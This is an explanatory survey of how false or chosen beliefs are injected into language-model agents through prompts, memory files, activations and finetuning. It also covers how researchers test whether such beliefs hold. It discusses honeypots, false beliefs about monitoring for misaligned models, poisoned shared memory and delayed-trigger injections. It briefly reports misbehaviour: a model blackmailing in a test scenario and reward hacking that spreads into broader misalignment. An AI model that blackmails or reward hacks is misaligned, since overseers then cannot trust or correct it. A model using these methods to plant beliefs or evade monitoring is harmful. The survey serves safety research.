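# Injecting and persisting beliefs in language-model agents: methods, durability and interference

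## Where an agent's beliefs are held and why people change them

Belief injection means putting a claim into an AI agent so that the agent treats it as true in its answers, reasoning and actions. These agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from vast amounts of it. A developer might inject a claim to correct an outdated fact. Safety researchers often inject claims they know to be false to see what a model does in a made-up situation.

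Researchers in this field define "belief" by behaviour. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) define it loosely as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense. In one test case, they trained a model to believe that the usual oven temperature for a cake is 450°F, when it is actually 350°F. The false claim is harmless, easy to check and at odds with nearly every recipe in a model's training data. It also has implications for other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked models to write code for a smart oven, which should reveal a belief in 450°F without a direct question about temperature.

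### The model and the agent around it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. In each layer, the model multiplies the vectors by matrices of stored numbers called weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to the existing vectors. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone changes them. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they are new for every text. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

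The context window is the text the model can read at once: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the surrounding software adds.

An agent is a model inside a loop. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write one turn of the loop as

a = π(o, m, Q)

where π is the agent's policy, which the language model carries out, o is what the agent currently observes, m is whatever it has retrieved from memory, Q is the task and a is the action. The action may be a reply to the user. It may also be a call to a search engine, an edit to a software repository or a note for later. The result goes back into the context window and the loop turns again.

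### One false claim in four places

Hu and colleagues sort agent memory by whether it is held in text, activations or weights. Anyone who wants a belief to last also needs to separate text in the context window from text in a file, because the two are lost under different conditions. The cake claim can therefore be held in four places: the context window, a file, the activations or the weights.

The simplest place to hold a belief is the context window. A claim such as "cakes bake at 450°F" enters it when a developer writes the claim into the instructions, a user states it, or the agent fetches a web page that contains it. The claim is lost when the session ends. Each session of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The claim can disappear sooner if developers free up space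 during a long session, and Anthropic directly supports two techniques for doing so. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, so a claim made by the user survives only if the summary keeps it. Clearing old tool results removes a claim that came from a fetched web page but keeps a record that the call took place.

External memory is a store outside the model, often a folder of text files. In the system described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete files, and the developer's software carries them out. An automatic instruction tells the model to look in the folder before doing anything else, and warns that its context window "might be reset at any moment". A note about 450°F therefore remains after the session ends until the agent, a user or an expiry rule deletes it, or someone edits the line to read 350°F. Deletion may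 still leave traces, since the stores described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* keep earlier versions, which developers can roll back to or redact.

A stored note has no effect until the agent reads it. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes it has written for itself, so a claim about cake further down won't influence it at that point.

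The third place an agent's beliefs can be held is the activations. All text in the context window produces activations, but a developer with access to the model's internals can also set some of them directly, for instance by adding a chosen vector at one layer each time the model runs. The belief then need not appear in the text. The developer can also save computed activations and reuse them. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, groups such methods under "latent memory", which keeps past experience in activation space without changing the model's parameters. The model therefore loses the belief when the developer stops adding the vector or discards the saved activations. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposal for organising agent memory, describes latent memory as efficient but typically lost at the end of a session.

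The last place is the model's weights. A belief that someone has put there by editing or training is an implanted belief. It needs no prompt or file, and it is present in every session and every copy of the model.

A weight edit is a calculated change to selected weights, meant to alter one stored fact. Slocum and colleagues give the cake claim in the form such methods require: "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F". The edit keeps the subject and replaces the old object, 350F, with the new one, 450F.

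Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text. The training software measures how much probability the model gave to each actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. If "450°F" follows "preheat the oven to" often enough in the text, the model becomes more likely to predict it there. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the method Wang and colleagues used, the text is a set of machine-written documents that assume the claim is true.

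Finetuning every weight in a large model is expensive, so researchers often train a LoRA adapter instead (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). They freeze each chosen weight matrix W and learn a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. If B and A have an inner width, or rank, of 16, they contain about 262,000 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. Slocum and colleagues implanted their false facts this way in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights.

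Further training may weaken or overwrite an implanted belief. A developer who saved the old weights can restore them, and one who kept a LoRA adapter as a separate file can leave it out. An implanted belief is therefore hard to remove mainly for people who have only the finished model. *MAPLE* notes that anyone can read and correct text in a memory store, whereas knowledge in weights "feels native" but is less transparent.

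### The order of training

Developers build a model in stages, so a belief added early must survive more further training than one added late. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole sequence of stages for one model family, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. A model learns most of what it knows about cakes during this stage. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens teaches the model to handle long texts. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training as an assistant.

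Post-training turns it into one. Olmo 3 was first finetuned on example responses, then trained on pairs of better and worse responses to prefer the better ones. Reinforcement learning came last, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that score well. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, training up to the end of the long-text stage took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, and post-training took about nine days.

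Midtraining is the loosest of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training. The definition also requires some general pretraining text to stay in the mix; without it, the procedure is continued pretraining. The paper compared the two on models of 70 million and 160 million weights. Models trained on the mixture did better on code and mathematics after finetuning, and forgot less of what they had learned before. These models are tiny by current standards, but the finding is relevant to injection because anyone who trains a belief into a model has to decide how much ordinary text to mix in.

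Researchers inject beliefs at different points in this sequence. Slocum and colleagues trained an already post-trained model on their documents and tested it without further training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from a base model, trained it on documents, and then did the chat training. Their injected content therefore had to last through later stages that may work against it.

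### Why people inject beliefs

The least controversial reason to change a model's beliefs is to correct them. A model's pretraining text stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and doesn't cover later events. Wang and colleagues list the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project, among the events after the cutoff. To supply a single fact like this, the prompt or a memory file may be enough.

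Safety testing is one reason to give models false beliefs. Researchers build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to be misaligned to study how misalignment arises, and these often need specific beliefs about themselves or their situation. Researchers also build honeypots, staged situations in which a misaligned model would do something observable that a well-behaved one would not. Both depend on the model treating the setup as real. In a small demonstration, Wang and colleagues used implanted beliefs to get models with harmful objectives to take detectable actions. They also suggest giving a misaligned model false beliefs about how closely its developer monitors it.

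A third use is to replace hazardous knowledge. A developer trains the model on wrong information about a dangerous subject instead of trying to erase what it knows. Wang and colleagues found that models trained this way almost always gave the wrong information instead of what they had known, even under jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). Their other abilities were unaffected. The researchers describe the setting as simple, and it falls short of an attack by a determined expert with plenty of time.

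These uses set different standards. Wang and colleagues note that false beliefs about monitoring only need to make the model less certain. Replacing hazardous knowledge demands much more, because the new belief must hold under attack and the model must remain good at everything else. A model organism, by contrast, is still usable if it has become somewhat worse at arithmetic.

Developers also use injection to teach a model how they want it to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company trains on that document. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution, along with fictional stories of AIs behaving well, and trained models on them. In one test, a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone for its own ends, the training cut the blackmail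 rate from 65% to 19%. Across their experiments, the gains from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

They also turned the same documents into chat exchanges and found that these taught the facts less well. They hypothesize that a model learns most true information from documents during pretraining, whereas chat training might only teach it that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about the topic. Training on documents first and chat second has since spread. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment that trains a model on documents about a constitution, then on answers that follow it, then with 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judges each answer against the constitution.

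Training a model to believe that 450°F is the right temperature for a cake won't make it true, but a belief about the model itself, such as "Claude tends to be honest", can become true because the model has learned it and acts accordingly.

Unwanted content enters by the same routes. A web page that gives a wrong temperature enters the context window just as a correct one would. When several agents share a memory store, an error written by one can mislead the rest. Anthropic's managed version lets developers make a store read-only and logs which agent and session wrote each memory. Pretraining text can also carry beliefs that nobody chose to inject. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude probably learned what to expect of AIs partly from science fiction, in which AIs often behave badly, and fell back on those expectations where its safety training had gaps.

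### Dumbrava's proposal

The theoretical paper *Belief Injection for Epistemic Control in Linguistic State Space* (Dumbrava, 2025) uses the term "belief injection" for an agent whose entire state of mind is a set of ordinary-language sentences stating its observations, inferences, goals and rules. Injecting a belief means adding a chosen sentence to that set to steer what the agent thinks and does next. The term is useful for all four places where beliefs are held, although Dumbrava's version covers only an agent built from sentences.

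The baseline is what Dumbrava calls naive injection. If S is the agent's current set of sentences and p is the new one, then

S′ = S ∪ {p}

Naive injection adds the new sentence to the agent's state S and changes nothing else. If S already contains "cakes bake at 350°F" and the new sentence gives a different temperature, the agent holds both, and the formula doesn't determine which one it will use.

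Dumbrava's alternative is to pass the sentence through an operation called assimilation:

S′ = A(S, {p})

Assimilation checks whether p is relevant and whether it coheres with the rest of S. If there is a conflict, it revises beliefs based on how firmly the agent holds each one and how credible the source of p is. It may also infer what p implies in context. In the cake example, it could remove the 350°F sentence and adjust any recipes that depend on it. It could also reject p, so an injection can fail in an agent that assimilates well. A stricter variant tests whether p is appropriate before assimilating it, and leaves S unchanged if it is not.

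Dumbrava describes this framework as conceptual and theoretical groundwork, gives no algorithm for the coherence check and reports no trial on a working agent. Dumbrava also warns of hostile injections, including beliefs that look benign and cause harm only when some later condition is met, and proposes filters and authentication without testing them.

The contrast describes real memory systems. Hu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between appending each observation to memory and an update step that merges duplicates and resolves conflicts. Claude Code handles its instruction files in a way that is close to plain insertion. It joins all the files it finds into one text, and Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

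The framework fits model weights much less well, because weights contain no list of sentences to add to or check against. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

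## How to test whether the agent believes the claim

Asking a model how hot the oven should be for a cake is the easiest test of whether it believes the answer is 450°F. A model that passes may have learned only to produce that number after that question. It may also be copying the claim from its prompt or playing along with what looks like a game. Most earlier work on knowledge editing checked direct recall and simple logical consequences, which can't distinguish these cases from belief.

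Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, which is how far an injected claim behaves like ordinary knowledge from pretraining. They test generality (whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it), robustness (whether it keeps the claim when the claim is questioned or argued against) and internal representation (whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements it learned in pretraining).

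### Tests of use, pressure and activations

Three tests measure generality. In a downstream task, the model does a job that depends on the claim, such as building a web page with a sample cake recipe. A causal-implications question is about a consequence of the claim, such as what heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that the claim affects only through several steps. The model might estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run.

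Another false claim is that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The model trained on synthetic documents attributed the programmes' growth to the made-up research and answered $66 million. A model with the claim in its prompt also cited the effect but answered $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from an edited model that never mentioned it. These are single samples, but they show that a model can cite a claim in its reasoning without the claim having much effect on its answer.

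To test robustness, the researchers start with open-ended questions and then add pressure in three ways:

- A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the model that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The researchers show the model a text that agrees with the claim and ask what is false in it.
- A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argues against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

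One claim was that in August 2022 Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections, when they had rejected it. When asked to find the error in a text reporting that the amendment had passed, the prompted model immediately identified the result as the error and added that 59% had voted against. The model trained on documents raised a minor objection about the status of a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

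For internal representation, the researchers train a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and separates statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. It is a logistic regression:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the activation vector at the last token of a statement, and training sets the vector w and the number b. For Llama 3.3 70B, the team trained the probe on layer 35 activations from 200 true and false statements that put real entities, such as an airline, into the right or wrong category. They then tested it on multiple-choice questions about the injected claim, pairing each question once with the false answer and once with the true one. A question counts towards the belief rate only if the probe gets both wrong, for example by labelling the false answer, 450°F, true and the true answer, 350°F, false. A probe that labelled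 each answer at random would do this for about a quarter of the questions.

This standard probe is not trained on injected claims, so it tests only for a broad resemblance to truth, whereas an adversarial probe is trained on them. The team injected 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not injected. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. In a short summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues explain that an accurate probe suggests that the model "knows" the injected claim is false even if it never says so, while a high error rate suggests that it believes the claim.

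### Four classes of claim and three methods

The model's prior knowledge strongly affects how hard a claim is to inject. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false claims into four plausibility classes.

| Class | What the claim conflicts with | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | Nothing in the training data | The US dropped its April 2025 "Liberation Day" tariffs within days | 5 |
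| Before-cutoff | Reports of a recent event, but no basic knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | 5 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane | 5 |
| Egregious | Basic science, history or everyday knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 9 |

The cake claim is in the egregious class, and its full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Nine of the 24 claims are egregious, so any average over the whole set is weighted towards the hardest cases.

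The researchers assigned the plausibility classes by rule of thumb, but they also measured plausibility as the probability the unmodified model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question. That probability predicted how well training on documents would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted this much less well.

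They then compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one claim at a time. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to one layer's weights. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the responses. The belief rate on the behavioural tests is the share of classifiable responses that agree with the false claim.

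| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Passes, except on egregious claims | Fails | Passes, except on egregious claims |
| Causal implications, Fermi estimates | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Self-scrutiny and critique | Fails | Fails | Passes on most claims, weak on egregious ones |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives up the claim | Fails | Passes on most claims |
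| Standard truth probe | Passes, except on the most egregious claims | Fails | Passes, except on the most egregious claims |
| Adversarial truth probe | Fails | Fails | Passes on all after-cutoff and 3 of 5 before-cutoff claims |

Prompting works as well as SDF until someone challenges the model, so the pressure tests are the most informative for choosing between the two methods. Some tests that sound demanding don't distinguish them. When the researchers asked the open-ended questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, prompted and SDF models held to the false claims as firmly as in English.

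AlphaEdit's poor results are good evidence against using it for a complicated story, but much weaker evidence about how well it changes one isolated fact. Slocum and colleagues describe each claim in a universe context, a several-paragraph account of a world where the claim is true. AlphaEdit replaces single associations, so they had to split each account into one-sentence edits.

SDF's weakness on egregious claims also varies with the test. One such claim is that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that makes code reviewers skip whatever follows. On open-ended questions, the SDF model's answers agreed with this claim 80% of the time. But when the researchers showed models the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither SDF nor prompting did well on egregious claims.

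### How scoring rules change the belief rate

The judge sorts each response as agreeing with the false claim, agreeing with the true one, or ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues discard the ambiguous responses. For open-ended questions about events after the training cutoff, they also exclude refusals, because models often reply that the event is too recent. The finetuned models refused 20% of the time and the unmodified model 50%.

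Suppose a researcher asks each model 100 questions about an after-cutoff claim and gets those refusal rates. The other counts here are invented. The trained model agrees with the false claim 56 times and the true one 14 times, gives 10 ambiguous answers and refuses 20 times. The untrained model agrees with the false claim 28 times and the true one 12 times, gives 10 ambiguous answers and refuses 50 times.

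| Responses counted | Trained model | Untrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answers only | 56/70 = 80% | 28/40 = 70% | 10 points |
| Everything except refusals | 56/80 = 70% | 28/50 = 56% | 14 points |
| All responses | 56/100 = 56% | 28/100 = 28% | 28 points |

The training looks almost three times as effective in the last row as in the first, although both rows score the same transcripts. Training changed the model's answers and also made it more willing to answer, but the first row doesn't show this second effect. Counting only clear answers is appropriate for finding out which version of events the model holds when it gives a definite answer. The last row is the relevant one for a honeypot, where the model needs to act on the claim in most runs.

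The unmodified model's high score in this example is realistic. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events for the after-cutoff class, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in most of their false versions the event didn't happen. The false version was often more plausible to the unmodified model, so a belief rate in this class is hard to interpret without that model's rate as a baseline.

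The judge's instructions for grading silence also differ between tests. Suppose 100 responses about bakeries include 40 that use 450°F, 10 that use 350°F and 50 that give no temperature. The causal-implications judge should generally count silence as agreement with the truth, since a model that had never heard of the false claim wouldn't bring it up. The belief rate is then 40%. The Fermi judge must mark silence as ambiguous, which excludes those responses and raises the rate to 80%. A reader can therefore compare methods within one test, but a gap between scores on two tests may come from the grading.

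### Longer reasoning, larger models and models that know the technique

A model might reject a shallow implanted belief if it reasons for longer. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used SDF to implant six claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, and varied the reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day, and forced an exact length by cutting the reasoning off or blocking the token that ends it. Every version told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts.

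Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth when the false claim was egregious and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages of text, because the model only repeated itself after that, so it doesn't show what an agent would conclude over a long task. Slocum and colleagues also suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe. If so, a model trained to question such beliefs might behave differently.

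Larger model size didn't weaken implanted beliefs either. The researchers implanted the same number of claims in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Scores on open-ended questions were near the maximum at every size. On multiple-choice questions and side-by-side comparisons, larger models believed the false claims more. Gemma and Qwen 3 sometimes scored about 20% lower than Llama on those two tests, possibly because the team had developed its method on Llama 3 70B. The method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and best on the largest, although the team had to train them on synthetic chats instead of documents.

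A future model might have read about SDF and realise what is happening to it. To simulate this, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the technique before implanting any beliefs. In a separate test, they put the post in the system prompt of models they had already trained. Neither change reduced the models' belief in the implanted claims.

The researchers also opened every training document with a notice that it was synthetic text meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims, even though the model readily recognised such documents as false when asked about them. Training on chats whose system prompt called the claims false and told the model to pretend otherwise did block belief in every class of claim. When the prompt was removed, the model went back to giving true answers. The researchers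 think it had learned the claims as part of a role, so its ordinary answers didn't change.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants SDF to keep working, but they all come from models released by 2025. The experiments tested only how knowing about the technique affects a model, not how having a reason to resist it does.

### Whether a high score means belief

The role-play result is a problem for these tests because a model that is only pretending to believe a claim could pass many of them. In an independent replication of the SDF experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model whose system prompt told it to pretend a false claim was true scored 100% on all four of the original measures of belief. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also warned that it had just been finetuned on something false.

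Slocum and colleagues ran the same kind of control, with more reassuring results. The model that was pretending to believe did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions but badly once it was told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The prompt's wording may explain why the two results differ, since their instruction also told the model to say what it "actually" believed. If so, the test separates pretence from belief only when the prompt clearly tells the model to stop pretending.

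Another approach is to test whether the model still asserts the claim when doing so would cause harm. Slocum and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm, expecting that a well-behaved model that was only pretending would stop before hurting someone. The SDF models held to the subtle and before-cutoff claims more than the pretending model did. The independent replication tried a harsher version, with documents presenting bleach as a good sports drink and users who planned to drink it. No method, including finetuning, scored well. The finetuned model had also done poorly on some ordinary questions about bleach, so it may never have believed the claim. Harm tests are imperfect in any case, because models sometimes produce harmful output while plainly role-playing.

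Judges can also mistake compliance for belief. For example, a model may discuss Fibonacci ratios simply because the task mentions traders clustering around certain price levels. To guard against this, the judge's instructions for downstream tasks require specific knowledge that the response couldn't have taken from the question, and make "ambiguous" the default verdict.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a stricter rule for claims that sit in the prompt. A response fails if the model cites the prompt as its source, even in its private reasoning. This is sensible, since people don't usually cite their instructions when they state something they know. Under this rule, the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored near zero on the main tests because it almost always cited the prompt when it went along with a claim.

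A model can also learn to satisfy this rule. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt, and belief rates rose on tests outside that training. They warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust, so they also read the model's activations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, when a team keeps adjusting its method until the scores go up.

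#### What the probes detect

An adversarial probe that detects an implanted falsehood from the agent's activations might only have learned to recognise synthetic training text. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted 20 true claims by the same process, because a probe that reacted to synthetic text alone would classify those as false too. When they left the true claims out of the probe's training, it detected more of the before-cutoff falsehoods, so SDF does leave traces unrelated to truth.

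The control doesn't remove every such clue. The team broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features and found that some respond to hypothetical scenarios and others to whether something is normal or conventional. Their synthetic documents also contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that difference. Failing an adversarial probe is therefore weak evidence that the agent disbelieves the claim. Passing is stronger evidence of belief, but it rules out only a linear separation that carries over from other topics.

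Standard probes, by contrast, can be too easy to fool. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts made true and false statements less linearly separable in general. A probe may therefore label an implanted claim as true partly because it has become worse at telling true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their probes still worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

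Probes and behaviour can also give conflicting results. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested falsehoods that those people would have believed, such as Darwin's view that an invisible aether carries light. They scaled the probe's readings so that 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Finetuning on 300 in-character answers per figure made the model adopt the right identity 98.4% of the time. But the probe's readings for the falsehoods rose by only 0.05, and the model defended the falsehoods in only 14.2% of cases when told that many experts disagreed.

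A more thorough form of character training raised the defence rate to 62.3% and the movement to 0.124. The researchers also tested a model with emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. It defended its test claims 56% of the time, but its falsehoods about historical evils moved by 0.28. The character-trained model therefore defended its claims at least as often, with less than half the internal change. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different claims, but it still shows that measuring how often a model defends a claim is a poor substitute for examining its internals. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and not strictly whether the model takes it to be true.

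The two studies' results on prompting appear to conflict. Slocum and colleagues found that prompting led standard probes to classify a false claim as true, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that it caused little change inside the model. The most likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues' prompt stated the false claim and argued for it, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt described a person and left the model to infer what that person believed.

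#### Beliefs that change with the setting

A model may also act on a claim in one setting and reject it in another, as the inverse-cube gravity model did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this inconsistency is a general problem in working out what models believe, and that it probably depends more on the content of the claim than on how the model acquired it. A developer who needs a model to act on a claim in a particular setting has to test the claim in that setting.

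None of the standard tests covers further training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable and useful to developers. The model passed their versions of the direct, generality and robustness tests, and it judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did.

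If a model trained on documents meant to teach it that reward hacking is harmless had come to believe this, then learning to reward hack shouldn't have made it worse in other ways. Jose and Stastny tested this by training such a model with reinforcement learning on coding problems where it could cheat. Its overall misalignment scores ended between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. The model's answers before reinforcement learning gave no sign of this outcome, though the study used only one base model and one training environment.

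## Stating a belief in the prompt

Writing a claim into the system prompt takes a minute and doesn't change the model's weights. But Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models often abandon the claim when challenged. These models also tend to attribute the claim to the prompt instead of stating it as fact.

### How the claim reaches the answer

A model draws on earlier text through attention. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them vectors. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token so far, then adds up those tokens' values v in proportion to the match:

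weight on token s = exp(q·k_s/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)

output = Σ_s (weight on token s) × v_s

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

Suppose the system prompt gives 450°F as the temperature for cakes and the user wants a recipe. At "preheat the oven to", some attention heads may put a lot of weight on the "450" in the prompt and copy it forward, making "450" a more likely next token. The feed-forward modules, which process each token separately between attention steps, make "350", the temperature learned in pretraining, more likely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways the model can end up using the stored temperature instead of the prompt's: the heads fail to retain what they copied, or the feed-forward modules overwrite it. The attention weights alone don't show which is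 happening. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that some tokens attract a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested whether 31 models answer from memory or from the prompt, using prompts that state a false capital (London for Poland, say) and then ask for the capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Post-training had no consistent effect. Across six kinds of fact, it made memorised answers 13 percentage points less common in Qwen3 models but 21 points more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The wording of the question mattered most. In Qwen3-14B, switching between a plain question and a sentence starting "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 points.

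When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-sentence claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, all 31 models followed the prompt more, by a median of 19 points. The gain ranged from 1 to 57 points, so it is still worth testing the prompt on the model and the kinds of question the agent will get.

Even a weak source moves the answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and attributed them to a professor, a friend or a dog. On average, a hint added a roughly constant amount c to the log-odds of the suggested answer:

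ln(p′/(1 − p′)) ≈ ln(p/(1 − p)) + c

where p is the answer's probability without the hint and p′ its probability with it. If c were 2, an answer at 10% would rise to 45%, and one at 90% to about 98.5%. The shift persisted when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source. One small model, Qwen 3.5 2B, wrote in its reasoning: "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

### Acting on a claim and asserting it

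That model acted on a claim without asserting it as its own knowledge. This is fine for a developer correcting an outdated fact, and perhaps better, since a reader of the answer can see where the correction came from. It is a problem in a honeypot, because a model that reasons "according to the information I was given, this is a live system" may behave differently from one that believes the system is live.

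*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model credits the prompt for an answer by attending back to the claim there. The study used four models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then had to attribute the answer to either the document or its own knowledge. The researchers edited the model's key-value cache after the answer but before the attribution question. This cache stores the keys and values of tokens the model has already processed.

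Deleting the document from the cache, or replacing it with an irrelevant one, didn't change any of the model's reports about the source of its answer, but copying in the cached question and answer from another run did. In one pairing, both runs answered "Paris", but one had read that Paris is the capital of France and the other had read an unrelated neutral sentence. After the copy, the model that had read the neutral sentence credited its answer to the document. In every eligible case, the report matched the run that the cache was copied from, although the words of the question and answer were the same in both runs.

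The attribution therefore depends on a trace that forms while the model reads the question and answers it. Afendulev and colleagues don't know whether the trace records that the document was relevant or that the model used it. They tested only short dialogues with one wording of the source question, and switched off Qwen's written reasoning. Still, they could reverse the attribution without changing the answer, so a model that stops crediting the prompt may still get its answer the same way.

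### Training one model to believe any tagged fact

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one that trains a model to believe any fact a researcher places inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF, and most of their results come from Qwen3-8B.

They started with a bank of 10,280 false facts in 31 domains, from astronomy to video games, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each paired with a true counterpart. The main training set uses 1,025 of the facts. Other Claude models wrote up to 500 documents for each fact, including news articles, textbook passages and scripts, all of which assume that the fact is true. Each document then became one training row with its own fact in front. One row looks like this:

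| Part of the row | Content | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| System block, tokens 0–44 | The tagged fact: in December 2026 the Juno mission found that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished | No |
| Document, tokens 45–231 | A short piece titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot", with the remark that textbooks "now say 'was'" | Yes |

The "No" in the table refers to a masked loss. The model reads the system block, but the training software scores its predictions only on the document:

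loss = −Σ ln p(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 45 to 231

Training therefore rewards the model for predicting, after it has read the tagged sentence, a document that assumes the sentence is true, and never for producing the sentence itself. Across a thousand unrelated facts, a general habit of writing as if the tagged statement were true lowers the loss on every row.

The model can also lower the loss by memorising the false facts, and it will then assert them when the tag is absent. Models trained on documents alone had a belief rate of 0.56 without the tag, even at the lowest learning rate tried. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added about 29,000 chat examples to the roughly 497,000 documents. Many of these examples pair an ordinary instruction with the original model's answer, to teach the model to behave as before when the tag is absent, empty or contains an irrelevant fact. Some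 documents also contain true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that a falsehood follows.

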